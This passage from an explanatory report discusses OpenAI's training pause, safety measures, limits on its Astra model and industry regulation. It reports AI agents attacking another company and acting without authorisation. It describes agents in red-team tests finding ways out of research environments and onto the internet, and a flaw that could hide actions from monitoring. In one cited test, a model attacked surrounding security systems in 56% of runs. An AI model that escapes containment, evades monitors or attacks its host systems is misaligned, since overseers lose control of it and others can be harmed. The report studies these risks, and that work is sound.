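OpenAI had commercial reasons to pause, though. Its agents had attacked another company, and it later told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Another incident could have brought lawsuits, lost customers or tighter regulation. A factorised or myopic system is meant to prevent failures that may leave no evidence of this kind, so a developer would have less immediate reason to adopt one.

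The short pauses didn't remove every weakness. Before training resumed in October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet, which the company says it fixed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Redwood Research and METR, another AI safety evaluator, had also found vulnerabilities in a review earlier that year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI cited security for both pausing and resuming, so its statements don't show whether rivals influenced how long it waited.

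### Limits on the finished product

OpenAI also accepted restrictions that customers would notice. It said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that only a small group of testers would initially get Astra's advanced cybersecurity capabilities, and that other defenders would get access later. It warned that its checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. ChatGPT users might be able to review a paused action and continue, but for developers who connect their own software to Astra, the task would stop.

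Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems. A security company might prefer a rival's less restricted model. OpenAI reduced this disadvantage by concentrating the strictest limits on one kind of work, and it plans to relax them as it improves the checks. More accurate checks would let it reduce the disadvantage further without weakening protection, but relaxing the limits only because customers complain would give up some of that protection.

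Some of Astra's safety training may help sales. OpenAI tested whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very difficult task. With the usual safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. A company that gives an agent access to its computers has good reason to pay for that difference. OpenAI attributes the improvement in alignment partly to more careful and consistent grading during reinforcement learning. Better grading is commercially easier to accept than a myopic objective because it lets a developer keep outcome-based training.

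### Rules that apply to rivals too

According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow development without help from regulators. If a rule binds every developer, none gains an advantage by skipping the precautions it requires. Anthropic points to laws in California and New York and to the European Union's code of practice, which require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

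So far these rules have done more to make developers' policies comparable than to make them equally strict. A company that must publish a framework but can choose most of its contents can still weaken a voluntary promise that goes beyond the law, as Anthropic did. Legally requiring a particular restriction would protect a careful developer better, but regulators would first need to know which restriction works and how to check that companies use it. This is easier for a filter that outsiders can test than for myopic training.
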